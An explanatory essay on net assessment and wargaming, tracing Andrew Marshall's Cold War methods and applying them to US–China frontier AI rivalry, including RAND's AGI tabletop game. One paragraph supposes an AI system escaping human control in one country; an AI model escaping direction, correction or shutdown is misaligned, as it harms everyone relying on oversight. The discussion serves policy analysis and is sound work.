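# Net Assessment and Wargaming Applied to Advanced AI Competition

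## The two methods and the contest they are applied to

Net assessment and wargaming are two ways of studying a rivalry. A net assessment compares rivals' strengths, weaknesses and trends over years. Analysts use it to diagnose the competition and leave the choice of policy to others. A wargame is a simulated conflict in which human decisions shape events. The Prussian army took up wargames in the 1820s, and the US Department of Defense set up an office for net assessment in the 1970s. Researchers now apply both methods to the contest between the United States and China over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

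In one such game, the players act as the American president's senior security advisers. US intelligence agencies tell them that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) within twelve months. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The players discuss what the news means for the country, argue over options, and must send the president a recommendation. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of this scenario, each a single playing by one group, at RAND, an American research institute with a long history of defence work.

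The advisers need answers to two questions. The first is how the two countries compare in AI and which way the comparison is moving, which net assessment addresses. The second is what people in those positions would do with that information. Nobody can look this up, so RAND's researchers run wargames in which participants play those roles, and observe what they do.

### What each method does

The word "net" comes from accounting. *Net Assessment* (Bracken, 2006) compares it to the net profit of a business, which is revenue minus costs. An assessor likewise weighs Red (the adversary) against Blue (one's own side) and judges the result. Large organisations often fail to do this. In the 1950s, analysts at RAND overestimated the Soviet nuclear threat because nobody had told them that Soviet bombers had unreliable engines and that few of the aircraft could have reached the United States. The handful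 of intelligence officers who knew could not talk about it, and the Pentagon officials who read RAND's studies had no reason to suspect the error.

Definitions of net assessment vary. The Forge, an Australian defence publication, reproduces the US Department of Defense's broad definition of it as a comparative analysis of military, technological, political and other factors. An overview from USAID, the American aid agency, treats it as a set of practices rather than a single activity. There is more agreement about its purpose. Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment for decades, wrote that it should be diagnostic and should not recommend the size or shape of forces. Defence Connect's *What would the Pentagon's Yoda have said about the Defence Strategic Review* reproduces the passage and gives the reason: assessors whose work feeds directly into a budget dispute will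 come under pressure to distort it.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) defines a wargame as an activity in which players' decisions affect events, and those events affect their next decisions. It uses this definition instead of NATO's official one at the time, a simulation of a military operation using set rules and data, because NATO's left out the players and would have included a computer model running without them. NATO has since published its own handbook, which also requires players making decisions, together with friction and feedback. Someone must also decide the results of the players' moves, using rules, calculation or an umpire's judgment, which wargamers call adjudication.

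RAND's AGI game is a tabletop exercise, a short wargame that consists mostly of discussion. It takes about two hours, according to Girven, who works on the programme. It barely meets the British definition of a wargame, since the major developments appear to come from the script and not from the players' decisions.

The two methods also overlap. Bracken lists war games among the standard tools of net assessment, alongside scenarios, trend analysis and considered judgment. War games also draw on net assessment, because anyone who writes a game about a Chinese AGI programme needs some prior view of what China could afford and build.

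Four other kinds of work go on in the same offices, often under the same loose label of "thinking about the future".

Forecasters estimate how likely a specified event is, usually by a specified date. *AI 2027*, a long scenario from the AI Futures Project, is a forecast, although it reads like a story. It draws on wargames and trend extrapolation, but its stated goal is predictive accuracy.

Intelligence analysts work out what the other side has and intends. The RAND game opens with an invented example of such intelligence, a report of a $200 billion programme. Net assessment starts from reports like this and adds what an article published by the U.S. Space Force describes as an equally hard-nosed evaluation of one's own side, which intelligence agencies do not provide.

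Scenario planners describe several possible futures, without predicting which will happen, so that officials can see how a policy would fare in each. RAND has published eight such futures for AGI. In "Cold War 2", many actors develop AGI and America's rivals gain power. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt development.

Game theorists write down each side's options and payoffs and calculate what a rational player would choose. RAND has done this for the AGI race using the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Bracken thinks such models have been of little use in net assessment because they treat a state as a single rational decision-maker. For example, much Soviet weaponry made more sense to analysts once they knew which design bureau had powerful political allies.

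### The contest in December 2026

The strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China's field is wider and changes faster. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of serious developers there. The best known are DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba, and they commonly release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Their rankings change from month to month. Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to *As the world debates the risks of AI* (ABC News, 2026). In late October a successor ranked fourth, three points behind the best American model, according to the South Korean newspaper article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026).

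Estimates of how far China trails the United States in AI depend heavily on the measure. Measured in time, the lag is mostly more than half a year. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since 2023 at seven months, with a low of four and a high of fourteen. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in the spring and placed it about eight months behind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a lag of up to nine months. Measured in test scores, the US lead is very small. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's AI Index, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gives about 3%.

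Scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggest one reason why figures showing near parity and figures showing a wide gap can both be accurate. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the Chinese model scored 98.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test that required rewriting software in another programming language, they scored about 42% and 78%. Easy tests show little difference between models, so averaging over enough of them gives near parity.

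The American advantage is clearest in compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes mainly from specialised chips, and since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced ones to China. Capital matters as much. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026), testimony to a US House committee, compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, roughly nine times as much per company per year. Chan expects the chip controls to slow China for now and perhaps to speed up its own chip industry later. The controls are still tightening, and in November the US Commerce Department moved against Chinese firms renting advanced chips in data centres abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve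 humans, Bessent says* (2026). The best AI chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese orders for it were few.

The two countries may also not want the same thing. Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI but want AI spread through factories, hospitals and government services, although companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about AGI. In autumn 2025, Froman's *China, the United States, and the AI Race* asked whether Americans were running toward the wrong finish line, and noted that China had installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024 against about 34,000 in the United States. Net assessors would call this an asymmetry, meaning a lasting difference in how two rivals are equipped, organised or motivated that one of them can exploit. The RAND game therefore assumes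 a sharp turn in Chinese policy, and a player who knew Chan's testimony might reasonably have doubted the intelligence report from the start.

Loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, is a danger that does not fit the picture of a race. If a system escaped control in one country, the other could suffer too, so each government has some stake in its rival's safety precautions. In January 2026, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) convened a meeting with members of Congress and security researchers, and the agenda included loss of control, misuse and the spread of dangerous capabilities. The participants took the risks seriously even though they regarded AGI itself as a contested idea.

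The two governments have begun, in a small way, to act as if they accept this. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also planned a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. In November, according to Bessent, the two presidents agreed that a human should be involved in any major military decision.

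All these parties have poor information about one another. When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, it placed the model's coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI then ran its own software test and found the model well below the older Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was easy to check because anybody can download it. If a laboratory keeps its strongest model private, outsiders have only the laboratory's own claims. Chan judges that Chinese laboratories probably also use smuggled chips and computers rented overseas, both of which are hard to count. American officials have little better information about their own companies. Later in the RAND game, a leading US firm announces that it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers to be AGI and asks for government support, and the advisers must judge whether to believe it.

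### No past cases to count

Forecasters can start from how often recessions or coups have happened, but they have no such record for the arrival of AGI or for a crisis between nuclear powers over who will have it first. Girven gives this as the reason for the RAND exercises, which put people in conditions without ready precedent and aim at preparedness rather than prediction. He counted 52 runs across nine scenarios, and the page for RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

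Bracken illustrates an older argument for this sort of work with a story about the strategist Herman Kahn. In the 1970s Kahn told a roomful of Pentagon officials that he and his colleagues were the world's experts on how to end a nuclear war. When one official objected, Kahn replied that he had put two junior people on the question for a couple of days, which was more thought than the entire Department of Defense had given it. The department had, however, studied many ways a nuclear war could start. Bracken's point is that organisations frequently have no estimate at all on important questions, and they need one before its accuracy can be an issue.

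People turn to net assessment and wargaming because competition over advanced AI lacks precedents. That is a good reason to use these methods but a weaker reason to believe their results, since checking the results would require those same precedents. Two days of thought may be better than none and still lead to wrong conclusions, and an afternoon spent vividly role-playing a president's cabinet meeting can leave participants more confident than they should be.

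The methods were also developed for slow, visible military competition. Bracken shows what a long view reveals with the number of Chinese missiles facing Taiwan, which rose from almost none to more than 800 in twenty years. The change in any one year was small, and missiles can be counted. Kimi K3 fell six places in about two months, and a model is a file, which is harder to count than a missile. Some of the AI contest does resemble the older kind, since chip factories and large data centres take years to build and are difficult to hide. Much of the rest happens quickly and inside companies. Can these methods produce reliable conclusions about a contest that is fast and partly secret?

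## Net assessment: how one is put together

Andrew Marshall worked out most of the method before he had an office devoted to it. He joined RAND in 1949 with a master's degree in economics, and by the early 1960s he was trying to explain why the Soviet Union bought the weapons it did. *Casting Net Assessment* (Schutte 2015), a study of Marshall's early career, describes how he and his colleague Joseph Loftus traced the growth of Soviet forces from 1946 to 1961 and concluded that it had resulted from decisions inside a large bureaucracy. They also concluded that Soviet responses to American moves were much less calculated than many American planners believed. Those planners pictured an arms race in which each government studied the other's purchases and responded rationally.

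Marshall took some of his ideas from the study of companies. The economists Richard Cyert and James March had argued that a firm's behaviour results from conflicts among the groups inside it, and Marshall thought the same was true of an army. He also consulted teachers of business strategy at Harvard. The result was a classified report for the US Air Force, *Long-Term Competition with the Soviets*. A German translation of its summary, RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972), starts from the premise that the two countries were in a long arms competition that arms control might shape but would not end. While most analysts of the day asked whether the arms race was stable, Marshall asked how well the United States was doing in it and whether the country was spending efficiently enough to stay in.

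Money matters so much in this scheme because Marshall treated each side's military budget as roughly fixed over any short period. Planners who spend freely to guard against unlikely dangers have less for likely ones, and a rival led to spend on harmless things has less for dangerous ones.

### From the question to the diagnosis

After moving to the White House staff, Marshall set out the purpose of net assessment in memoranda of 1972 and 1973, which Skypek (2010) quotes in *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment*. An assessment should tell a senior official whether the country has a problem, how big it is, whether it is getting worse and what causes it. Two of Marshall's later assistants offered shorter definitions. Eliot Cohen called net assessment the appraisal of military balances, where a balance is the relation between two rivals' forces in one defined area.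 Stephen Rosen called it the analysis of how national security establishments interact in peace and war. Cohen's definition, taken literally, could be met by deciding which side is stronger, while Rosen's also requires an account of how each side's choices affect the other's.

The assessor first chooses the competition to assess, which may be a region, such as Central Europe, or a type of force, such as navies. This choice affects the answer. In 1974 the US Navy compared its ships with the Soviet fleet. Marshall objected in *Comments on the US/Soviet Navy Net Assessment* (1974) that American fighters based in Iceland and Norway could shoot down Soviet bombers before they came within range of the ships. The Navy had left out those fighters because they belonged to the Air Force. Omitting them made the fleet look more exposed than it was and the case for buying more ships look stronger.

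How far ahead an assessment looks also matters. An earlier committee, which President Truman created in January 1953, produced yearly estimates of what a nuclear exchange would do to each country, looking no more than about two years ahead. Skypek describes scenarios that look twenty to twenty-five years ahead, and uses two invented countries, Green and Orange, to show why. Green buys new combat aircraft for a decade but cannot afford precision bombs for them, so Orange sees little to worry about. Then Green's economy booms, it buys the bombs, and its whole fleet soon becomes dangerous. Orange would have had years of warning if it had followed Green's aircraft purchases and economic growth together.

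Next the assessor describes both sides in the same terms. Marshall's list covered training, logistics, how each country designs its equipment, and how its purchasing rules affect costs and delays, as well as weapons. Even information about one's own side is hard to get. Cohen noted that the armed services were reluctant to give a civilian office material critical of their readiness, and Rosen found much of the Pentagon's data imprecise or out of date. When Marshall tried to compare American and Soviet forces in 1970, with some help from James Schlesinger, he found no adequate information on Soviet logistics or the readiness of Soviet units. He also found no suitable method for judging how the two forces would fare against each other. He recommended a study of twelve to eighteen months to do it properly.

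A net assessment describes long trends, because a single year's figures are a poor guide, and it also describes asymmetries. *Workshop on Asymmetries in Exploiting Technology as Related to the U.S.-Soviet Competition* (deLeon and Digby 1976), the papers from a 1976 workshop sponsored by Marshall's office, includes a good case from the 1920s and 1930s. A naval treaty limited Britain and the United States to 135,000 tons of aircraft carriers each, and Japan to 81,000. Anyone comparing tonnage alone would have put Britain level with the United States, but British naval aviation fell behind that of both other countries. Robert Love, a historian at the US Naval Academy, reports that most historians attribute this to organisation. British admirals did not have full control of their own aircraft between 1918 and 1937, while American and Japanese admirals did.

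An organization can easily miss an asymmetry of this kind between itself and a rival. Bracken's example is General Motors, which in the 1970s studied Ford and Chrysler closely because they bought the same steel and hired from the same labour markets. Toyota and Nissan controlled production and inventory in a fundamentally different way, and General Motors missed how they competed.

Marshall also wanted to know how the rival judged the military balance. He argued in 1982 that Soviet planners probably used different scenarios and different measures of effectiveness, and so might reach quite different conclusions from the same forces. Deterrence depends on the opponent's estimate of what would happen in a war, so an American estimate of the balance is useful for deterrence only if Soviet leaders would recognise it. After Marshall moved to the Pentagon in 1973, Schlesinger, by then Secretary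 of Defense, asked him to find out what Soviet leaders noticed about American forces. According to *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024), the research suggested that the top leadership paid close attention to counterforce weapons, which can destroy the other side's weapons and command posts.

The assessor must then say what remains uncertain. Skypek's outline ends with a list of questions that need more work. Marshall's 1972 summary goes a little further by proposing Bayesian methods, in which analysts assign probabilities to possible developments and revise them as evidence comes in. Planners can then weigh risks instead of simply preparing for the worst. The summary also proposes games in which teams plan each side's forces over several years, which reveal the limits on both sides.

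The assessor is supposed to stop here, because Marshall wanted a diagnosis without recommendations. Skypek compares the assessor to a physician who finds a disease early, when the patient still has several treatments to choose from, though physicians usually recommend one.

### Counting weapons and judging them

In 1966 Marshall told a meeting of political scientists that adding up each side's forces evaded the problem of military power, because the totals don't show how one force would do against another. He gave the example of Germany's attack in 1940. The French and British had forces and equipment at least comparable to the Germans', but they lost in weeks because the Germans used theirs better.

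Marshall's comments on the Navy's 1974 assessment show what he wanted in place of totals. He agreed with the Navy's general message but called its measures crude. One chart counted an American aircraft carrier as equal to a Soviet ship carrying missiles, and left out submarines armed with torpedoes. The same chart showed the American position improving dramatically as soon as the fleet received Harpoon, a new anti-ship missile. Marshall asked why nobody had done this before if it was that easy, and whether the Soviet Union would do nothing in the meantime.

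He suggested instead charting how many tons of explosive each navy could deliver at each distance from its ships. The curve for missiles would drop sharply at their maximum range, while the curve for carrier aircraft would slope down gradually because an aircraft can trade bombs for fuel. Analysts could then adjust for the chance that a missile or aircraft reaches its target. For anti-submarine forces, he proposed weighting each ship or aircraft by its probability of destroying a submarine in a standard encounter.

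In a hypothetical example, one navy has 40 escorts, each with a 10% chance of sinking a submarine it meets, and another has 20 escorts with a 30% chance each. If each escort meets one submarine, the first navy expects to sink 4 submarines and the second expects to sink 6. The smaller fleet is 50% more effective by this measure, although it would look half as strong to an analyst who only counted ships.

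Even the better chart does not show who is ahead, because the two navies had different jobs. The United States needed to protect shipping across oceans and put forces ashore abroad. The Soviet navy only had to disrupt this, which Marshall thought easier, and he doubted that matching the Soviet fleet would be enough for American purposes. The US Navy had also written that the Soviet Union could outbuild the United States. Marshall replied that between 1968 and 1972, a lean period for the US Navy, American yards had built 1,513,000 tons of warships and support vessels, while Soviet yards had built 511,000. Tonnage is itself only a count, but the difference was enough to make him ask where the claim came from.

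The balance also depends on the kind of war one assumes. In a long war fought only between the two navies, Soviet submarines are the main danger and the United States should buy more ships to hunt them. But Soviet supply arrangements in Europe suggested a war lasting a few weeks. Marshall thought that in such a war air transport might matter more than convoys, and the Navy's anti-submarine forces would not help much. He suspected that people still assumed a long war at sea mainly because analysts in the 1960s had found it convenient to study.

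### Bombers and Soviet air defence

The best-known use of net assessment concerns American bombers and the Soviet defences against them, as part of the competition in strategic nuclear forces from 1945 to the mid-1970s.

The United States had an air force devoted to intercontinental strikes. The Soviet Union had made air defence a separate service, with a leading place among its armed forces. The Soviet army, which at first controlled the strategic missiles, cared mostly about targets in Europe and Asia. Loftus, Marshall and Schlesinger traced these Soviet priorities to the German invasion of 1941. Balzer adds that German air raids on Moscow left a lasting mark on the Soviet leaders, who put their own survival first.

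Soviet spending fits this history. From 1945 to the early 1960s, Balzer writes, the Soviet Union put more resources into air defence than into strategic offensive forces. It also spent an estimated 1–2% of GDP on a network of underground command centres. The air defence spending baffled American officials, because defences built to stop bombers did nothing against the ballistic missiles that were replacing them. Robert McNamara, Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, called the Soviet air defence effort the greatest single military error in the world, and cut back American air defences. The two countries valued the same kind of weapon very differently, which net assessors would call an asymmetry.

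This leads fairly directly to the diagnosis that Soviet leaders would keep paying for air defence well past the point American planners thought sensible, at the expense of other things. The diagnosis also suggests an opportunity, because a bomber that flew close to the ground could slip under the existing defences, and Soviet planners would probably pay to rebuild them rather than lose an investment they cherished. Schlesinger and Marshall regretted that McNamara had cut the development of such a bomber. In the late 1960s and early 1970s the Soviet Union built defences against low-flying aircraft, at great expense.

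To estimate how much money a bomber programme could have drawn away, analysts need the difference between what the Soviet Union would spend on air defence with the bomber in service and what it would spend without it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the Soviet military budget is 100 and that 15 of it goes to air defence once the bomber flies. If habit and old fears would have led Soviet planners to spend 11 anyway, the bomber has diverted only 4, so that is the amount to compare with its price. Analysts can roughly estimate the 15, but nobody can observe what the Soviet Union would have spent without the bomber.

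The argument is therefore weaker if Soviet planners overspent on air defence out of habit, because less of that spending can then be attributed to an American bomber. Balzer reports that the Soviet Union continued to invest heavily in air defence even after McNamara held back, and offers this as proof that restraint did not calm Soviet fears. The continued investment is good evidence of a habit, and it also suggests that much of the money would have been spent without a new bomber. The existing B-52s were still a threat, however, and would account for part of the spending.

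The figures are poor. "More than on strategic offence" is only a ranking, so a planner can't use it to work out how many roubles a bomber could shift. Marshall acknowledged in his 1972 summary that it was very difficult to compare the two countries' military spending accurately. The uncertainty was large enough to reverse the diagnosis. In the late 1960s, CIA analysis indicated that the Soviet military budget was growing while its share of total spending stayed the same, which implied that the Soviet Union could keep going and eventually pull ahead. Schlesinger had argued in 1960 that American intelligence drastically underestimated the Soviet defence burden, and he suspected that the Soviet Union could not sustain it. Diverting Soviet money would be worth a great deal if Schlesinger was right, but rather less if the CIA was. In September 1973, the White House ordered the first national net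 assessment, on what it cost each country to produce, maintain and operate comparable forces.

The example therefore supports a conclusion about direction with some confidence, but a conclusion about amount with very little. The case for building the bomber also requires that the money come out of other Soviet weapons rather than living standards, and that the new defences not be good enough to stop the bombers. Someone must also weigh the danger of playing on a nuclear power's fear of attack, since that fear drives the spending. Marshall's list of likely American goals included both reducing the chance of accidental war and making it harder for the Soviet Union to compete, and he accepted that such goals would conflict.

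Marshall did not always keep to diagnosis. His 1972 report made the fairly bold recommendation that the United States steer the competition into areas where it had the advantage. In 1986 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger launched the Competitive Strategies Initiative, whose task forces proposed strategies against the Soviet Union that a war game committee then tested. According to Andre (1990), in *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies*, the initiative had essentially stopped working by January 1989, when the Reagan administration left office. Its collapse is some support for Marshall's rule. Unlike a diagnosis, which can outlast the official who asked for it, a programme that tells the services what to buy needs a secretary who will defend it.

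### What the method assumes

Net assessment needs an identifiable rival. Identifying one was easy in 1973, but it has not always been, as General Motors found. Even people who know the rivals can rank them wrongly. Bracken cites the journalist John Gunther, who interviewed leaders in six countries in the summer of 1941 and reported that Britain was the strongest military power in Asia. Within months it was plainly third, behind the United States and Japan. Allies complicate the assessment further, because they add to either side's strength only if they take part.

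The trends must also move slowly enough for an analyst to follow them and a government to react. The Cold War record on this is mixed. McNamara levelled off American strategic forces from 1965, with a ceiling of 1,054 land-based intercontinental missiles, and said that year that the Soviet Union had given up competing in numbers. The Soviet Union passed the American total on land by 1969 and had 1,572 such missiles by 1975. Anyone counting silos could see this ten-year buildup coming, but the Soviet Union took about four years to overtake the United States. Harpoon would have reversed the trend on the Navy's chart even faster. A trend is a weak guide wherever a single purchase or invention can reverse it, and such reversals may be more common in AI than in naval competition.

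The most important assumption is that organisations have predictable habits. Marshall stated it as a set of propositions about the Soviet Union, which Schutte reproduces. He argued that the branches of the armed forces shape what a country buys and usually keep their shares of the budget. Secrecy made this more pronounced in Moscow than in Western capitals, because few people saw enough to object. The yearly budget process also has a large effect. These claims are specific enough to test, which is a strength, and the example of Soviet air defence supports them.

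The missile build-up is harder to explain this way. For years the Soviet Union neglected intercontinental missiles, and then it bought them in enormous numbers. Schlesinger explained the early neglect by habit and technical weakness. The later build-up has been attributed to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis, to new technology and to rivalry inside the Soviet defence industry. Each explanation is plausible, but together they can account for an organisation either keeping its habits or dropping them, and an assessor in 1964 would have needed to know in advance which would happen.

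Marshall's framework also assumes that the rivalry will continue. The 1972 summary calls the competition essentially inevitable. It asks analysts to check this, but it also lists making the case for inevitability to a wider public among the most promising early tasks. Skypek writes that net assessors regard relations between states as inherently competitive rather than cooperative. This was a reasonable working assumption for the United States and the Soviet Union around 1970. But it makes a danger that both sides share hard to notice, because such a danger does not show up as an advantage for either.

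### A craft without a rulebook

Bracken calls net assessment a practice, like running a business, rather than an art or a science. Managers improve by learning several skills and using them together, with no formula for how much of each to use. Marshall wrote that the most productive resource in making an assessment was "sustained hard intellectual effort". In 2010, Skypek found no textbooks on net assessment, only a few articles and university courses by former practitioners, and concluded that people learned the method mainly through apprenticeship.

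Net assessors keep the method loose because most of their problems start with neither a defined objective nor known relations among the parts. Optimisation, which McNamara's analysts favoured, requires both. A formal model would have to assume them, and its results would then depend on choices that few readers of the assessment could see. Bracken advises keeping the models simple and putting the effort into interpreting the numbers.

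In May 1973 Admiral Thomas Moorer, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that nobody had properly defined net assessment and that civilians should not be judging military matters. The second objection was partly about protecting the military's authority, but people with no such stake also made the first. Shishko (1979), in *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future*, identified two rival schools in the study of long-term competition, one drawing on business planning and the other on economics. In 1990 Andre, who wanted the method to succeed, was still asking for better measures and more care in choosing them, sixteen years after Marshall had told the Navy much the same thing.

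The critics are right that if two competent assessors look at the same Soviet air defences and disagree about how much a bomber would change, the method gives them no procedure for finding out who is mistaken. Its flexibility helps in framing a question but makes the answer harder to check. Assessors can help by writing down their assumptions and numbers, so that a colleague can at least locate the disagreement. Outsiders have had little chance to check the Pentagon's own assessments this way, because many are still secret.

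## What net assessment foresaw and what it missed

Andrew Marshall ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from November 1973 to January 2015. The office produced roughly twenty-five net assessments in that time, and the government had declassified only one of them by the end of 2014. Outsiders know the rest mainly through people who worked for him, above all Andrew Krepinevich and Barry Watts. Their biography, *The Last Warrior*, portrays a man who saw further ahead than almost anyone in government. Michael Desch, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, reviewed the book with some irritation in *Don't Worship at the Altar of Andrew Marshall* (The National Interest, 2014).

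According to Desch, the biographers credit Marshall mainly with forcing a debate about how heavily military spending weighed on the Soviet economy, foreseeing a revolution in warfare, and identifying China early as the next great rival. Judging these claims requires knowing what he or his office said and when, what happened afterwards, and whether any official acted differently as a result. A 1988 commission report to which Marshall contributed is also worth checking because it contains projections for a particular year.

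### The weight of Soviet military spending

According to Gao Heng, a doctoral student at Peking University who reviewed the biography's Chinese translation in *缔造净评估* (高, 2021), the CIA long put the Soviet defence burden, the share of output spent on the armed forces, at 6–7%, and Marshall raised the figure to 10–20%.

The burden is military spending as a share of economic output, so a higher estimate can reflect more spending or less output. Suppose the Soviet economy is thought to produce 1,000 units a year and the armed forces to take 65 of them, a burden of 6.5%. An analyst who doubles the burden to 13% may have found that the forces take 130 units, or that the economy produces only 500. In the first case the Soviet military effort is larger or more wasteful than it seemed, and in the second the country is poorer. Either way, Soviet leaders would find the competition harder to sustain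 than the CIA believed.

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, with its economy in serious trouble. That is consistent with a high military burden but does not establish its size, since many things besides military spending can bring down a state. The upper end of Marshall's range was also double the lower end.

Desch doubts that the CIA was as wrong as the biographers maintain. He cites a declassified article from the agency's own journal, which is hardly a neutral source. According to the article, CIA publications had made clear by the mid-1970s that the Soviet Union would not become the world's leading economic power. His stronger point is that Marshall consistently and wrongly believed the Soviet Union used its resources more efficiently than the United States did, which fits awkwardly with the idea of a crushing burden. Desch also quotes a 1991 letter in which Marshall told a senior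 CIA official that the agency's estimates had been the main foundation for his office's work on military investment. The letter proves little, because Marshall had reason to be polite to an official whose help he needed.

Krepinevich and Watts think pursuing an accurate figure for the Soviet military burden may have been Marshall's most important contribution to American strategy in the last decade of the Cold War. Gao describes how the United States expanded its forces in the 1980s and started the missile defence programme known as Star Wars, both of which put pressure on a stagnating Soviet economy. Such a policy makes more sense against a rival with a 15% burden than against one with 6%. But neither Gao nor Desch shows that officials chose it because of Marshall's estimate.

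Gao reports that Marshall's staff found that Soviet decision-makers insisted on a success rate above 90% for a nuclear strike. The staff concluded that a missile defence stopping only 15% of incoming warheads would significantly affect the nuclear balance. Suppose, for illustration, that each Soviet warhead has a 70% chance of destroying an American missile silo. Two warheads aimed at one silo destroy it with probability 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, which meets the Soviet requirement. If the defence stops 15% of warheads, each warhead's chance falls to 0.85 × 0.7 = 0.595, and the probability for two falls to 1 − 0.405² = 0.84. A third warhead raises it to 0.93, so an attack on 1,000 silos would need 3,000 warheads instead of 2,000.

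An analyst who assumed that Soviet planners would settle for 80% would have found no effect on the number of warheads, because two per silo would still have been enough. The result therefore depended on knowing the standard Soviet planners used.

### Projections for 2010

The Commission on Integrated Long-Term Strategy's *Discriminate Deterrence* (1988) looked at least twenty years ahead. The commission's members included Henry Kissinger, Zbigniew Brzezinski and Samuel Huntington, and Marshall chaired one of its six working groups, so he deserves only part of the credit or blame for the report.

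| What the commission expected in January 1988 | What happened |
|---|---|
| China may have the second or third largest economy by 2010 | China passed Japan in 2010 to become second, at market exchange rates |
| China may well become a military superpower, but remain behind the United States and the Soviet Union | The Soviet Union had not existed for nineteen years by 2010 |
| The Soviet share of the world economy will shrink unless reform produces startling gains | Reform failed, and the country broke up in 1991 |
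| Japan's economy will probably keep growing, and Japan may choose to become a major military power | Japanese growth slowed sharply in the 1990s, and Japan had not made that choice by 2010 |
| In the years after 2000, stealth technology combined with very accurate weapons will offer new ways to stop invading forces far from the front | American forces used stealth aircraft and precision weapons against Iraq in 1991 |

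The commission correctly forecast China's economic rank twenty-two years ahead. It hedged with "may", "second or third" and a warning of large uncertainties about China's future, but the forecast was still good.

It did much worse on the Soviet Union. The commissioners considered that if Soviet economic reform failed, the regime might look for military successes abroad, or parts of the Soviet empire might try to loosen their ties. The second possibility is roughly what happened, and they gave it one sentence. Their advice assumed a strong Soviet Union for decades, and they wanted American defence spending to grow steadily with the economy. Less than four years later the Soviet Union was gone, and by 1994 the Pentagon was reducing its forces.

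Economic growth accumulates slowly, and the commission projected it fairly well. It had no comparable way to project the sudden collapse of a government.

### A revolution in warfare

In the early 1970s, Soviet officers began writing about what they called a military-technical revolution. The 1988 commission reported that the Soviet military seemed to expect much more precise and longer-range weapons to transform war. Krepinevich wrote the Office of Net Assessment's 1992 study of the idea, the only assessment the government had declassified by 2014. As Gao summarises the study, new technology would bring new capabilities, but armed forces would get the most from them only if they also found new ways to fight and organise themselves.

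Marshall's circle then renamed the idea the "revolution in military affairs". A retired senior officer told Desch that people in the Pentagon joked that the new name was meant to hide the idea's Soviet origin.

The 1992 study came a year after American forces had defeated Iraq using precision weapons, so the importance of such weapons was already clear. The study's forecast was that their use marked the start of something much larger. In a memo of 2 May 1994, published in *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall called the predicted revolution a "hypothesis or conjecture" that might come true over 20 to 30 years, and wrote that nobody could foresee its character or outcome.

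Marshall was bolder about what to do. Secretary of Defense William Perry had divided military spending into force size, equipment purchases, readiness to fight, and research. Perry said that in the 1970s the Carter administration had maintained force size and research while cutting purchases and readiness, and that this bet had paid off when budgets rose. In the 1990s the Pentagon was cutting force size, limiting purchases, and protecting readiness and research, and Perry wondered whether this was a good bet too. Marshall answered that he would cut the force further, and even the readiness of some units, if he needed the money for longer-term work. He wanted ten to twenty years of experiments with new concepts and organisations. His precedent was the 1920s and 1930s, when the armed forces that later did well had worked out how to use new weapons before the war began.

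The thirty years ended in 2024, and whether he was right is still hard to judge because he never wrote down what would count as a revolution. In 1999 he conceded in the foreword to a RAND volume that analysts still lacked a framework or adequate models for the effects of information warfare. Stacie Pettyjohn, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, has since asked in an article whether a revolution in military affairs is under way.

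The idea was influential. Gao writes that the United States and other major military powers adopted the term. Donald Rumsfeld, Secretary of Defense from 2001, valued Marshall's thinking on military technology, and Desch connects Rumsfeld's enthusiasm for high-tech warfare with the badly planned occupation of Iraq. Marshall's part in this is less clear. His biographers say he had doubts about the plans for the 2003 war, and in 1994 he had asked for a long period of experimentation. But he had also recommended a smaller force, and occupying a country takes many soldiers.

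### The early warning about China

Krepinevich defended the office again in CNAS's *The Pentagon’s Endangered Brain Trust* (2025), with China as his leading example. He writes that few people in Washington thought of China as a future threat in the 1990s, and most expected it to become a responsible member of the international community. The office's analysts concluded that China meant to build the capabilities to overturn the American-led order, a judgment Krepinevich calls prescient by several decades.

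The 1988 report supports him on timing, since it publicly stated that China would become a major military power, and Marshall had worked for the commission. It also supports Desch's claim that plenty of strategists reached the same conclusion independently, since its signatories included prominent figures such as Kissinger, Brzezinski and Huntington.

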